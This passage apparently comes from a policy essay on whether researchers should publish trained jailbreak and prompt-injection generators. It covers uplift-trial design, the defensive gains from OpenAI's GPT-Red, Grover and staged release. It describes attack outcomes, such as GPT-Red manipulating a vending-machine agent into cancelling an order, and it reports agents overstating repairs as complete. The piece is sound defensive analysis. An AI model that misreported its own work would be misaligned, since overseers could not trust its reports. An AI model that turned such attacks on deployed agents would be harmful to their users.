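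The comparison is also imperfect because a deepfake harms its victim as soon as someone makes and shares it, while a jailbreak or an exploit is only one step in a longer attack. Someone with no other skills may fail at the remaining steps. I would not apply the 430 to attack generators, because their audience is much smaller.

It would be safer to carry over only the qualitative finding that some demand for a finished model remains even when the method takes few resources to use.

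### Academic attack generators

None of the cases above involves an attack generator that academics trained and released. However, these are only the cases that came to light, without a systematic search, so they can't establish that criminals have never used one. Shahriar and colleagues warn that many published attack agents have capabilities that could help an attacker, but this is a judgement about what is possible and doesn't document actual use.

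How much the silence is worth depends on the chance that misuse would have led to a public report naming the generator. Call that chance $d$, and let $q$ be the probability of misuse that an author would have given before looking for reports. If no report exists, the probability becomes:

$$P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

Suppose $q$ is 50%. Seeing no reports of misuse lowers the probability that misuse occurred to 17% if misuse would come to light 80% of the time, but only to 49% if it would come to light 5% of the time.

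For jailbreak generators, $d$ is probably nearer the low figure. The attacker runs the weights privately, and the company behind the target sees only an odd request. AmpleGCG learned from inputs the older search had found, so its output probably looks much the same, and a company that spotted the attack might still blame the wrong tool. If the target also runs on the attacker's machine, nobody else sees the attack.

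An absence of reports can still rule out large-scale misuse. If each incident independently has a 1% chance of producing a report, there is about a 5% chance that 300 incidents would produce none. If the chance is 10% each, the same is true of 28 incidents. An author who finds no reports could therefore treat thousands of detectable incidents as unlikely, but dozens as quite possible.

The silence may also have a more reassuring explanation, that attackers have had little reason to use these generators. AmpleGCG did poorly against GPT-4, and the ARTEX users found cheap models that seldom refused. This explanation would not apply to a generator that worked well against the best-guarded current models.

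An author can raise $d$ before release by generating several thousand sample attacks and giving them to the companies whose models the generator targets. Those companies can search their stored requests for close matches from before and after the release date. Matches from before the release would show how often older tools produce similar attacks, and a jump afterwards would be better evidence of misuse than anything in the public record so far.

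## Running a trial that compares the paper with the trained model

A randomised trial gives better evidence of the added risk than a record of past misuse, which can't show what attackers would have done without a release. In the trial, chance decides who gets the weights and who gets only the paper, so with enough people, a large difference between the groups probably comes from what they received.

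No published trial appears to have directly compared an attack paper with the trained weights. The closest experiment is Jailbreak Foundry's comparison of paper and code, which used AI agents instead of people. However, researchers have run several human uplift trials, which test whether access to an AI model makes people better at dangerous tasks. A trial of an attack generator can borrow most of its methods from them.

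### Four groups with the same assistant

The trial needs four groups, or arms, each with a different package of material.

| Arm | What participants receive | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Material that is already public | The starting point |
| Paper | Background and the paper | Effect of the paper, compared with background |
| Code | Background, the paper and the training code | Effect of the code, compared with the paper |
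| Weights | Background, the paper, the weights and instructions for running them | Effect of the weights, compared with the paper |

The main comparison is between the weights arm and the paper arm, since that matches the definition of $U$. If the author will publish the code anyway, the weights arm should also get the code and be compared with the code arm.

Every arm of the trial gets the same current AI assistant, because real attackers have one. Without the assistant, people in the paper arm would fail at steps it could do for them, and the weights would look more valuable than they are. Most uplift trials differ in that only one group has AI.

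The assistant also has to stay the same throughout the trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift trials. One had seen a hosted model start refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. The provider can't change a downloaded model, and running one locally keeps the unpublished paper off another company's servers. But if attackers can use a stronger hosted model, a trial that uses a downloaded one will understate what they could do with the paper.

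Participants should come from three skill levels: people who have never run a language model on their own machine, people who have run one but never trained one, and people who have trained one. The middle group would probably gain the most from the weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise, so the author should randomise within each level. Colleagues are easy to recruit but are poor substitutes for attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, similarly warns that AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers.

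The target should be a separate copy of a model or program whose owner has agreed to the test, and the goal should be harmless, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a planted password. Participants use the weights on supervised machines that block copying and log every command, and staff wipe the machines afterwards. The trial has to finish before the paper comes out, because after that participants in the background arm could look it up.

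The time limit can decide the result. Training NVIDIA's generator took about 45 hours on 16 chips, so in a one-day trial the group given only the paper would fail even if everyone in it knew what to do. A fairer limit would be four weeks, with 40 hours of paid work and $2,000 of rented computing per person, which is enough for one training run as large as NVIDIA's.

The author also has to define success in advance. For example, a participant might count as successful if the submitted tool reveals the password in at least 10 of 50 hidden test cases, with 100 tries at each. Judges who don't know which arm a tool came from should run these tests. They should also try the tool on an updated version of the target and ask someone else to operate it, to check how useful it is.

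The success rates estimate $p^W$ and $p^P$. The time and money spent per attack help estimate the number of attempts, $a$. The time the paper arm takes to catch up gives a rough lower limit on the head start, $m$, for people who have to rebuild the tool themselves. The trial can't estimate the number of attackers or the harm per success.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 30% of participants succeed with the paper and 50% with the weights. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

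$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.3, $p_2$ is 0.5 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.4. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The numerator is 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, which gives 93 people per arm, or 372 in all, and detecting a smaller difference would take far more people.

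| Success with the paper | Success with the weights | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 24 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |

These figures cover one comparison at one skill level. Testing all three comparisons in the first table would raise 93 to about 125, because keeping false alarms at 5% overall requires a stricter threshold. Getting a separate answer for each of the three skill levels would triple the total.

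Paying 372 people $50 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $744,000, and their computing could cost as much again. The total, about $1.5 million, approaches the $1.9 million that the evaluation organisation METR (2026) gives as the cost of a biology trial with 153 people. Because this total is also about 200 times the $7,200 that a newcomer might spend on rebuilding a small generator, few academic teams will run a trial like this on their own.

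The trial needs fewer participants if each one attempts several targets. Five results from one person contain less information than one result from each of five people, because a skilled person tends to do well on every target. With five targets each and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's results, the number of participants per arm falls from 93 to $93 \times (1 + 4 \times 0.3)/5$, or about 41. The correlation of 0.3 is a guess until we measure it in a pilot.

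A pilot with 15 people per arm would detect the rise from 30% to 50% only about one time in ten, using Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. Suppose 5 of 15 people succeed with the paper and 8 of 15 with the weights. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −15 to +55. Reporting "no significant uplift" would be accurate but uninformative, because the interval includes both no uplift and a large one.

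The pilot could still reveal a huge effect. If the weights raised success from 20% to 80%, it would detect the difference about 87% of the time. It could also expose unclear instructions, broken software or a target that nobody can attack. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for studying how people interact with AI as well as whether they succeed. Fifteen people per arm may be enough to see where most participants get stuck.

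### What recent trials found

The largest laboratory trial is described by its researchers, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

One study gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on producing a virus, about half with leading AI models and half with only the internet. In cybersecurity, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) set hacking challenges for 157 people of varying skill, half of whom had AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. The most recent study, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared the company's downloadable model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3. Twenty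 novices had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus.

| Trial | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | On the easiest challenge, AI added 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants; results generally not significant |
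| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Reflection | 20 | Mean score 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3; median zero for both |

Hong and colleagues' trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because its interval runs from a fall of about three quarters to a rise of more than two and a half times. When planning the trial, they had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

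Their records of partial progress were more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A trial of an attack generator should likewise record who assembles the training data, who completes a training run, and who first breaks the easiest target.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with many of the same AI models, but their participants answered questions and wrote code instead of handling cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing estimates from such different kinds of study. Assignment in the Zhang trial was also only partly random, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. In one task, everyone received the research paper that documented the method, which is the closest these trials came to a paper arm. Zhang and colleagues think this probably narrowed the gap between the groups, because both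 started with the most important source.

The cybersecurity result is uncertain too. If about half of the 157 participants were novices, the margin of error on the 18-point gain would be up to 22 points.

Reflection's result depends on one person, who scored 56 with Kimi K3. Without that score, the Kimi average falls from 6.6 to about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges the outlier and the small sample, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The study can't support that conclusion, because it had no group without AI. It does show that most novices made little or no progress with either model in five hours.

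A larger study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights offers a better model for setting thresholds. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an old one. Only the gain for radiological plans met all these criteria.

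The revision comparison has a flaw that an attack-generator trial could easily repeat. People wrote a plan without AI on the first day and improved it with AI on the second, but no group spent a second day without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day. Researchers who want to give the weights to the paper arm halfway through should give them to a random half of that arm and let the other half continue with only the paper.

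### From participants to real attackers

Attackers often have more to gain than trial participants do. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people on their written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for good results, and note that this gave them little reason to cheat. According to Paskov and colleagues, rewards make the task more realistic but also tempt the control group to use forbidden AI tools. A trial of an attack generator largely avoids this problem, because every participant already has an AI assistant and the weights exist only on locked machines. The author can therefore offer a substantial prize for success.

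Participants' expectations are harder to control. People who know they received the weakest package may give up early. Reflection hid the names of its two models from participants, and an author could similarly avoid telling people what the other arms received.

Short trials favour whichever tool works immediately, but long ones may be outdated before they finish. METR counted four launches of leading models while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. In the cybersecurity trial, almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, later solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These models were already public in April 2026, a month before the human trial's results came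 out.

The same challenges went from too hard to too easy within months. Either extreme hides a difference between arms, since a tool can't improve on a 100% success rate and may not help enough to lift a rate of zero. With a current agent in every arm, all four groups might break an easy target. If real targets are equally easy, that would be good evidence of low uplift, but OpenAI's GPT-Red outperformed the model it started from only on harder tasks. The author should therefore use several targets, chosen in the pilot so that the paper arm succeeds on some and fails on others.

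METR suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each model. This schedule works only for releases that a company can reverse or restrict later. Nobody can recall published weights, so a trial that finishes after the release comes too late to affect it.

Even a precise trial result does not measure real-world harm. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold gain in a future repeat of that trial would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That judgement concerns biology, and the ratio for attack generators could be quite different. But a participant who extracts a planted password has also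 skipped most of a real attack, including choosing a victim, making money from the access and avoiding arrest.

A finding of no uplift also has limits. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that testing a single route to misuse can't rule out misuse through other routes. For example, a generator that doesn't help attackers against one chatbot may still help them against another.

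### AI agents as participants

AI agents could replace the human participants. The author would give each agent one of the four packages and the same budget and targets, then repeat the test whenever a better agent appears. Agents cost $12.21 per attempt in RECLAIM, and at that rate 372 runs would cost about $4,500. The saving is smaller if the generator is expensive to train. If all 186 agents in the paper and code arms each did a training run of NVIDIA's size, the computing alone would cost about $268,000.

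Ninety-three runs of one agent give a precise success rate for that agent, but they don't represent a varied population because they may all fail for the same reason. Testing several agents helps, but it still doesn't show how many people would struggle to install the software or misread its output.

Agents also reveal little about motivation. In the cybersecurity trial, novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Similarly, a bored teenager might keep going with weights that work within ten minutes but give up on a paper that requires three weeks of training runs. An agent will keep working in either case until its budget runs out, so a trial with agents would probably understate how much the weights help people who give up easily.

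Sometimes, though, an agent working alone is a fair model of the attacker. The operator who attacked Thailand's finance ministry let Hermes run commands without approval, and someone like that could give an agent the paper and tell it to build the tool. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so having a person in charge may even make the result worse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting results for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. If everyone in the trial has an assistant, the author can at least report the last two.

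Paskov and colleagues advise using agents to supplement human participants, not replace them, and suggest using agents in pilots. An author with a small budget could run agents through all four arms first, then recruit 15 people each for the paper and weights arms. If the agents rebuild the tool easily but most people in the paper arm give up, the weights would mainly help attackers who don't yet delegate the work to an agent.

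## Measuring what defenders gain

A trial like this measures what the weights add for attackers. Defenders can use the same weights, so the author has to subtract their gain from $U$. That gain should include only what public release adds beyond the realistic alternative, which is to publish the paper and share the attacks, or the generator itself, with the developers whose systems it breaks. An author who instead compares public release with telling nobody will overstate the gain.

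Let $N$ be the number of attacks that would succeed in a year if defenders had only the paper, $s_j$ the share of them that hit systems maintained by developer $j$, and $r_j$ the fraction of that share that the developer manages to prevent. The extra defensive gain from public release is then:

$$G = N \sum_j s_j \left( r_j^{\text{public}} - r_j^{\text{private}} \right)$$

Multiplying $G$ by the average harm per attack puts it in the same units as $U$.

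In an invented example, three large developers maintain the systems that suffer 9,000 of 10,000 attacks. They would prevent 60% of these, or 5,400, whether they received the weights privately or publicly. The other 1,000 attacks hit the systems of small developers whom the author would never have contacted. If the weights are public, the small developers who suffer 250 of these attacks use the weights and prevent 40% of the 250, or 100. Public release therefore prevents 100 more attacks than private sharing, and an author who credited it with all 5,500 would overstate its contribution by a factor of 55.

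Outside researchers could add more than the small developers do. If they used the public weights to find weaknesses that the large developers had missed, and this raised the 60% to 62%, the release would prevent another 180 attacks.

Private sharing can work on a large scale. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, while government AI institutes in the UK and the US received everything. The public got the test software and 95 attacks on one open model, Qwen, all of which had failed against every closed model. This limited the danger, but people can learn little from those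 attacks about the closed models' weaknesses. Researchers who want to test a model on the fuller set of 2,679 attacks can ask Gray Swan to run the test. Developers can also share a tool instead of its output, as Anthropic did with selected organisations in Project Glasswing.

### What each use requires

Defenders use attacks to train models to resist them (adversarial training), to test systems before deployment, and to build detectors that recognise attacks in live traffic. These uses need different parts of a release.

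| Use | Paper only | Sample attacks | Weights or hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Enough for a developer that can train its own attacker | Useful if there are many and they work on the developer's model | New attacks as the model improves |
| Testing before deployment | Tells testers what to try | Useful until models learn to resist them | New attacks on each version |
| Detection | Rarely enough to train a detector | Usually enough | More samples, under more settings |

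Hosted access gives defenders most of the benefit of having the weights, so their need for new attacks doesn't by itself justify releasing the weights. The main exceptions are defenders who can't let the generator's owner see their system and researchers who want to study the generator's internals.

Samples can quickly lose their value as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores on a set of known prompt injections that arrive through connected services such as email. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of them and GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, both resisted all of them, so the test can no longer be used to distinguish between those two.

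A test stays useful for longer if a generator can write new attacks for it. Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of human-written attacks from the Gray Swan contest against GPT-5.6, which resisted all of them. But almost 4% of the new attacks that OpenAI's generator wrote for the same kind of scenario succeeded.

### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

The best evidence on adversarial training comes from GPT-Red, the generator OpenAI described in July 2026. Its training used about as much computing power as a large post-training run at OpenAI, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented.

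GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defender models training at the same time. It earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack while still finishing their original task. Automatic checks rejected attacks that depended on access a real attacker wouldn't have. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, which gave the defenders harder examples to learn from.

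OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers on its own copy of the Gray Swan test, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

The 71-point gap overstates what the training contributed, because GPT-Red could also try attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them before submitting one. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had prompted to attack did about as well as the people when it couldn't do this, and much better when it could, though not as well as GPT-Red. The fairest measure of what the weights would add for another developer is GPT-Red's lead over a general model with the same tools. On the data-theft tasks described earlier, that lead was clear only on the hard ones.

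OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, with these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the chat itself | GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% |
| OpenAI's hardest direct-attack benchmark | One sixth as many failures as its best model four months earlier |
| A class of direct attack found by an early GPT-Red | Over 95% success against GPT-5.1, under 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol |
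| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

OpenAI found no loss of general ability, so GPT-5.6 didn't become harder to attack just by refusing more work.

Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads remain a bigger problem. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an August update to the system card reported that these attacks had an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would have a 54% chance of at least one success. To match that rate, the attacker would need something as good as GPT-Red, and OpenAI ran these tests without the other safeguards it uses in its products.

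It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways and OpenAI had already used weaker versions of GPT-Red to train several models in between. OpenAI hasn't published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues provides better evidence of cause. They trained copies of a smaller GPT-5-series model against three attackers: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its attacks first, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third attacker became robust fastest and ended up the most robust.

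Releasing GPT-Red's weights would not automatically pass on this benefit. A downloaded generator stays fixed unless its new owner keeps training it, which takes the method and a lot of computing power. In an early run against nine defender models, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so a developer with a different model would need attacks written for that model. When the attacker was trained but its defenders were not, it became good mainly against the defenders it had faced. Many academic generators train against fixed targets and may have the same weakness.

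The evidence is also mostly about prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's jailbreak test. OpenAI separately used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, counted in A100s, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many requests. Even if NVIDIA's newer H100 is three times as fast as an A100, that search used over 300 times as much computing as NVIDIA used to train its small generator. A developer with that much computing can build its own small generator, so its $r^{\text{public}} - r^{\text{private}}$ is probably close to zero.

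OpenAI published the method behind GPT-Red but keeps the model internal, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company will not release it. The case shows that a developer can make large defensive gains from an attack generator without releasing the weights, but it is much weaker evidence about what others can gain without them. Other leading companies could probably follow the published method, but a small developer couldn't afford to, and outside researchers can't run GPT-Red to check the results. Almost all the numbers come from OpenAI, which built the attacker, trained the defender on its output and tested one against the other. TechRepublic notes that independent testing is still needed to find out how well the gains carry over to other applications.

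OpenAI could address much of this without releasing the weights, for example by running GPT-Red on other developers' models at their request or letting an independent institute operate it. It has already shared at least one finding. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September that GPT-Red had found attacks that copied themselves between simulated agents. Outside commentators responded by advising companies to limit which agents can write to files or send messages, and a company can do that after reading a description of the attacks.

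An author with a small generator can run a version of OpenAI's controlled experiment before deciding on a release. The author would train several copies of one open model, each with a different resource: attacks from a generator rebuilt from the paper, a fixed set of samples, or new attacks generated with the original weights throughout training. The author should then test each copy against attackers that weren't used to train it. If the copy trained on samples does as well as the one trained with the weights, other developers don't need the weights to train their models to resist attacks.

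### Grover

The best-known argument that releasing weights helps defenders comes from *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), for which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues trained Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. The best detectors built on other models distinguished Grover's articles from human-written news with 73% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A detector built on Grover itself reached 92%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing strong generators was important for defence. They published the smaller versions and at first gave the largest only to researchers who applied, then made it public later in 2019.

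Part of Grover's advantage came from size. The Grover detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, while the competing detector that scored 73% had about 340 million. When the detectors were of similar size, Grover's lead was less than half as large.

Another of their experiments helps separate the value of having samples from the value of having the weights. With between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover, a detector did little better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%, and with thousands of articles from the largest model it approached 92%. Most of the gain therefore required a good supply of generated articles, which the owners could have provided without publishing the weights.

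Later work weakened the claim that a generator is the best detector of its own output. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a detector built on RoBERTa identified text from the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, with about 95% accuracy. RoBERTa has a different design and doesn't generate text the way GPT-2 does, yet it beat a GPT-2 detector of similar size. This result may differ from the earlier one partly because the generators and kinds of text were different, but it shows that a defender doesn't always need the attacker's weights.

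Detectors also do poorly on text from unfamiliar generators. When *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts from 11 models, such text easily fooled them, and so did changes as small as a different method of choosing each next word.

This limits how much a detector can count in favour of a release. If nobody outside the laboratory has Grover, nobody needs to detect Grover's articles, so a detector for them mostly offsets harm that the release made possible. It helps defenders overall only if it also catches text from generators that attackers have built or rebuilt themselves. An author can measure this by training a detector on the original generator's output and testing it on the output of the independent rebuild described earlier. High accuracy on the original and low accuracy on the rebuild would mean the detector adds almost nothing to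 $G$.

### Whether more jailbreak papers help

Some researchers doubt that defenders need many of the attack papers at all. In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Javier Rando compared jailbreak research to the long competition for higher scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. He argued that many papers take a known weakness, change the attack slightly and report a success rate a few points higher. Developers already know that fictional scenarios and encoded requests can get past a model's training, so they learn little from another example.

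Rando wants researchers to look for new kinds of weakness, or to attack defences whose makers claim they are robust. He also points out that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG instead of its slightly better successors. AmpleGCG is one of those successors, though its main advantage was speed.

Some colleagues replied to Rando that small advances train people and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but would still prefer that they work on more promising problems. Others replied that systems were becoming more robust in practice. He attributed most of that to the extra components around closed models, and warned that keeping these systems secret makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the underlying problem is closer to being solved.

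A stronger reply is that outside attacks expose false claims of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences, mostly for image classifiers, from papers at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the defences' creators had tested them with attacks meant to target that specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13, and most turned out to add little or no protection. They sent their results to the creators before publication, and every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which didn't answer.

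The pattern has continued with language models. Dziemian and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which attackers tailored their methods to the target and easily bypassed defences whose developers had reported a 0% attack success rate. The developers' own tests had not revealed the weakness, so anyone relying on those defences would have been less safe than they thought.

This reply doesn't really conflict with Rando's criticism, since he asks for this kind of work. It also supports publishing attacks more clearly than it supports publishing weights. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded without new technical tools, by studying each defence closely and adapting known methods to it. They could do this because every team had released its source code, and they released their attack code so that others could repeat the tests. They also concluded that nobody could automate this adaptation. That may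 no longer be entirely true for language models, because GPT-Red learned to adjust its attacks to each target.

They also found that several of the 13 teams had combined their defence with adversarial training and ended up with a less robust model than adversarial training alone would have produced. Training against an attack that often fails to find a weakness doesn't prepare a model for a stronger attack. A developer who trained only on a mediocre public generator could therefore gain a little robustness and false confidence.

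An author who claims that a generator will help outside testers can test this by running it on several defences that existing public tools fail to break. If the generator breaks one of them, that defence was less safe than people believed, and the author has good reason to publish the result. Other testers then need the weights only if they can't reproduce the result from the paper and a few samples.

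### Finding a flaw is easier than fixing it

A generator that finds software flaws helps defenders only if they can repair what it finds. In October 2026, Heldt, Turk and colleagues asked AI systems both to exploit and to repair the same flaws (*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*). The largest part of the study used 209 flaws that were already public.

| System | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired | Difference in percentage points |
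|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 |

The first two differences are large enough to rule out chance, but the third isn't. GPT-5.3-Codex also looks better for defence mainly because it was worse at attacking. It exploited 40 fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 and repaired three fewer.

AI models may have seen public flaws and their fixes during training, so Heldt and colleagues also tested seven systems in five software environments with no public solutions. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. Which score was higher also depended on the system. On a scale from zero to one, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and 0.23. These scores fit OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at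 exploiting them in real attacks, but someone who tested only Opus 5 would have concluded the opposite.

The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a successful repair also has to leave the software working. The researchers also chose software they knew well instead of a random sample. The results therefore don't establish whether AI favours attackers overall. They are still a good reason for an author to measure repair separately from discovery, on the kind of target that the generator attacks.

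Many apparent repairs were incomplete. In 92 of 524 checks (18%) made after a defender had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked. Some of those checks were of unfinished repairs, so 18% isn't the failure rate for final patches. In another experiment, an attacker who could read each patch won 115 of 117 rounds. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a patch that broke the software also counted as a win for the attacker, and many of the rounds came from the same sessions. Agents also judged their own work poorly. In a sample from the non-public tasks, 9 of the 12 repairs that agents had reported as complete didn't get full marks.

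This is a better argument for giving defenders a working generator than anything in the Grover case. A developer who receives a single exploit may block it and miss a closely related one, whereas someone with the generator can attack the repaired version again. But the affected developer can use the generator through private sharing or hosted access, so this benefit adds to $G$ only for defenders the author can't reach privately.

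### Measuring adoption

All these potential gains depend on defenders using what researchers release. An author can look for evidence that defenders used similar releases, and can collect such evidence for a new release.

| Measure | What to count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defences trained with it | Models or filters whose makers report using the attacks in training | Companies rarely list all their training data |
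| Developers' safety reports | Reports that name the tool and give a result | The developer may have received it privately |
| Access requests | Applicants who maintain or test a relevant system | Applying isn't using, and affiliations may be false |
| Time from release to fix | Days until new attacks from the generator mostly fail | Other changes to the system may be responsible |

The author should ask whether each sign of use depended on public release. OpenAI used the Gray Swan contest's scenarios to test GPT-5.6 within about four months of the contest paper, but it had helped design the contest and received attack data directly, so this is evidence for private sharing. OpenAI's tests also include Tensor Trust, academics' published collection of attacks from an online game. This is a better example of public data reaching a developer, although Sam Toyer, who led the Tensor Trust work,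 is also one of GPT-Red's lead developers and might have brought the data to OpenAI even if it had not been published.

There is less evidence that developers have adopted released attack generators. In its account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes using GPT-Red and attacks written by people, but doesn't mention a generator like AmpleGCG. Dziemian and colleagues note that Shade, a trained attacker from Gray Swan, has been used in evaluations of leading models, so a developer can evidently get this kind of testing from a specialist company instead of downloading a model.

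Academic researchers make more use of published attackers. The AutoDojo team needed two to test defences, and the published settings were enough. But withholding attackers hinders defence research, as Kurakin and colleagues found when they looked for earlier attackers to compare with their own.

Smaller companies may depend more on public tools. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial on Red Hat's developer site, shows how to test a chatbot with garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models. The tutorial is evidence that somebody expects ordinary developers to run such tests, but not of how many do or what they fix. Garak is also a general testing tool, so its popularity wouldn't prove that its users want the weights of a specialised attack model.

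Gated access could provide much better data. AmpleGCG's application form asks for an affiliation, so the Ohio State group could count how many applicants work on the models it attacks. The group could also write to them six months later to ask whether they had used the generator, what they changed as a result, and whether sample attacks would have been enough. Even a modest number of replies would be more informative than a download count.

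The time to a fix is the most direct of the four measures, but it needs a strict definition because a developer can announce a fix after blocking only the published samples, as the exploit-and-repair study illustrates. An author should set a threshold in advance, such as a 5% success rate for newly generated attacks, and record when the success rate against the version most people use falls below it. The clock should start when the developer first hears of the problem, which may be months before publication.

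OpenAI's published scores show how much this time can vary. On the set of known attacks through connected services, resistance rose from 65% for GPT-5.1 to 97% for GPT-5.2. On a harder set covering web search and other tools, it rose more slowly, from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 57% for GPT-5.2, 70% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A report that gave only the first set's scores would have made the problem look almost solved by GPT-5.2.

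Fixing a product built on a model can take longer still, because another company may have to do it. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut prices and cancel a customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, but new safeguards were still being tested when it announced GPT-Red in July. If someone had released a working generator that day, attackers could have used it on that machine before the fix was ready.

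## Choosing between full, staged and restricted release

An author who first shares a generator privately still has to decide whether and when to release it publicly. In 2019, OpenAI chose a staged release for GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published four versions of increasing size, with time to observe between them: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

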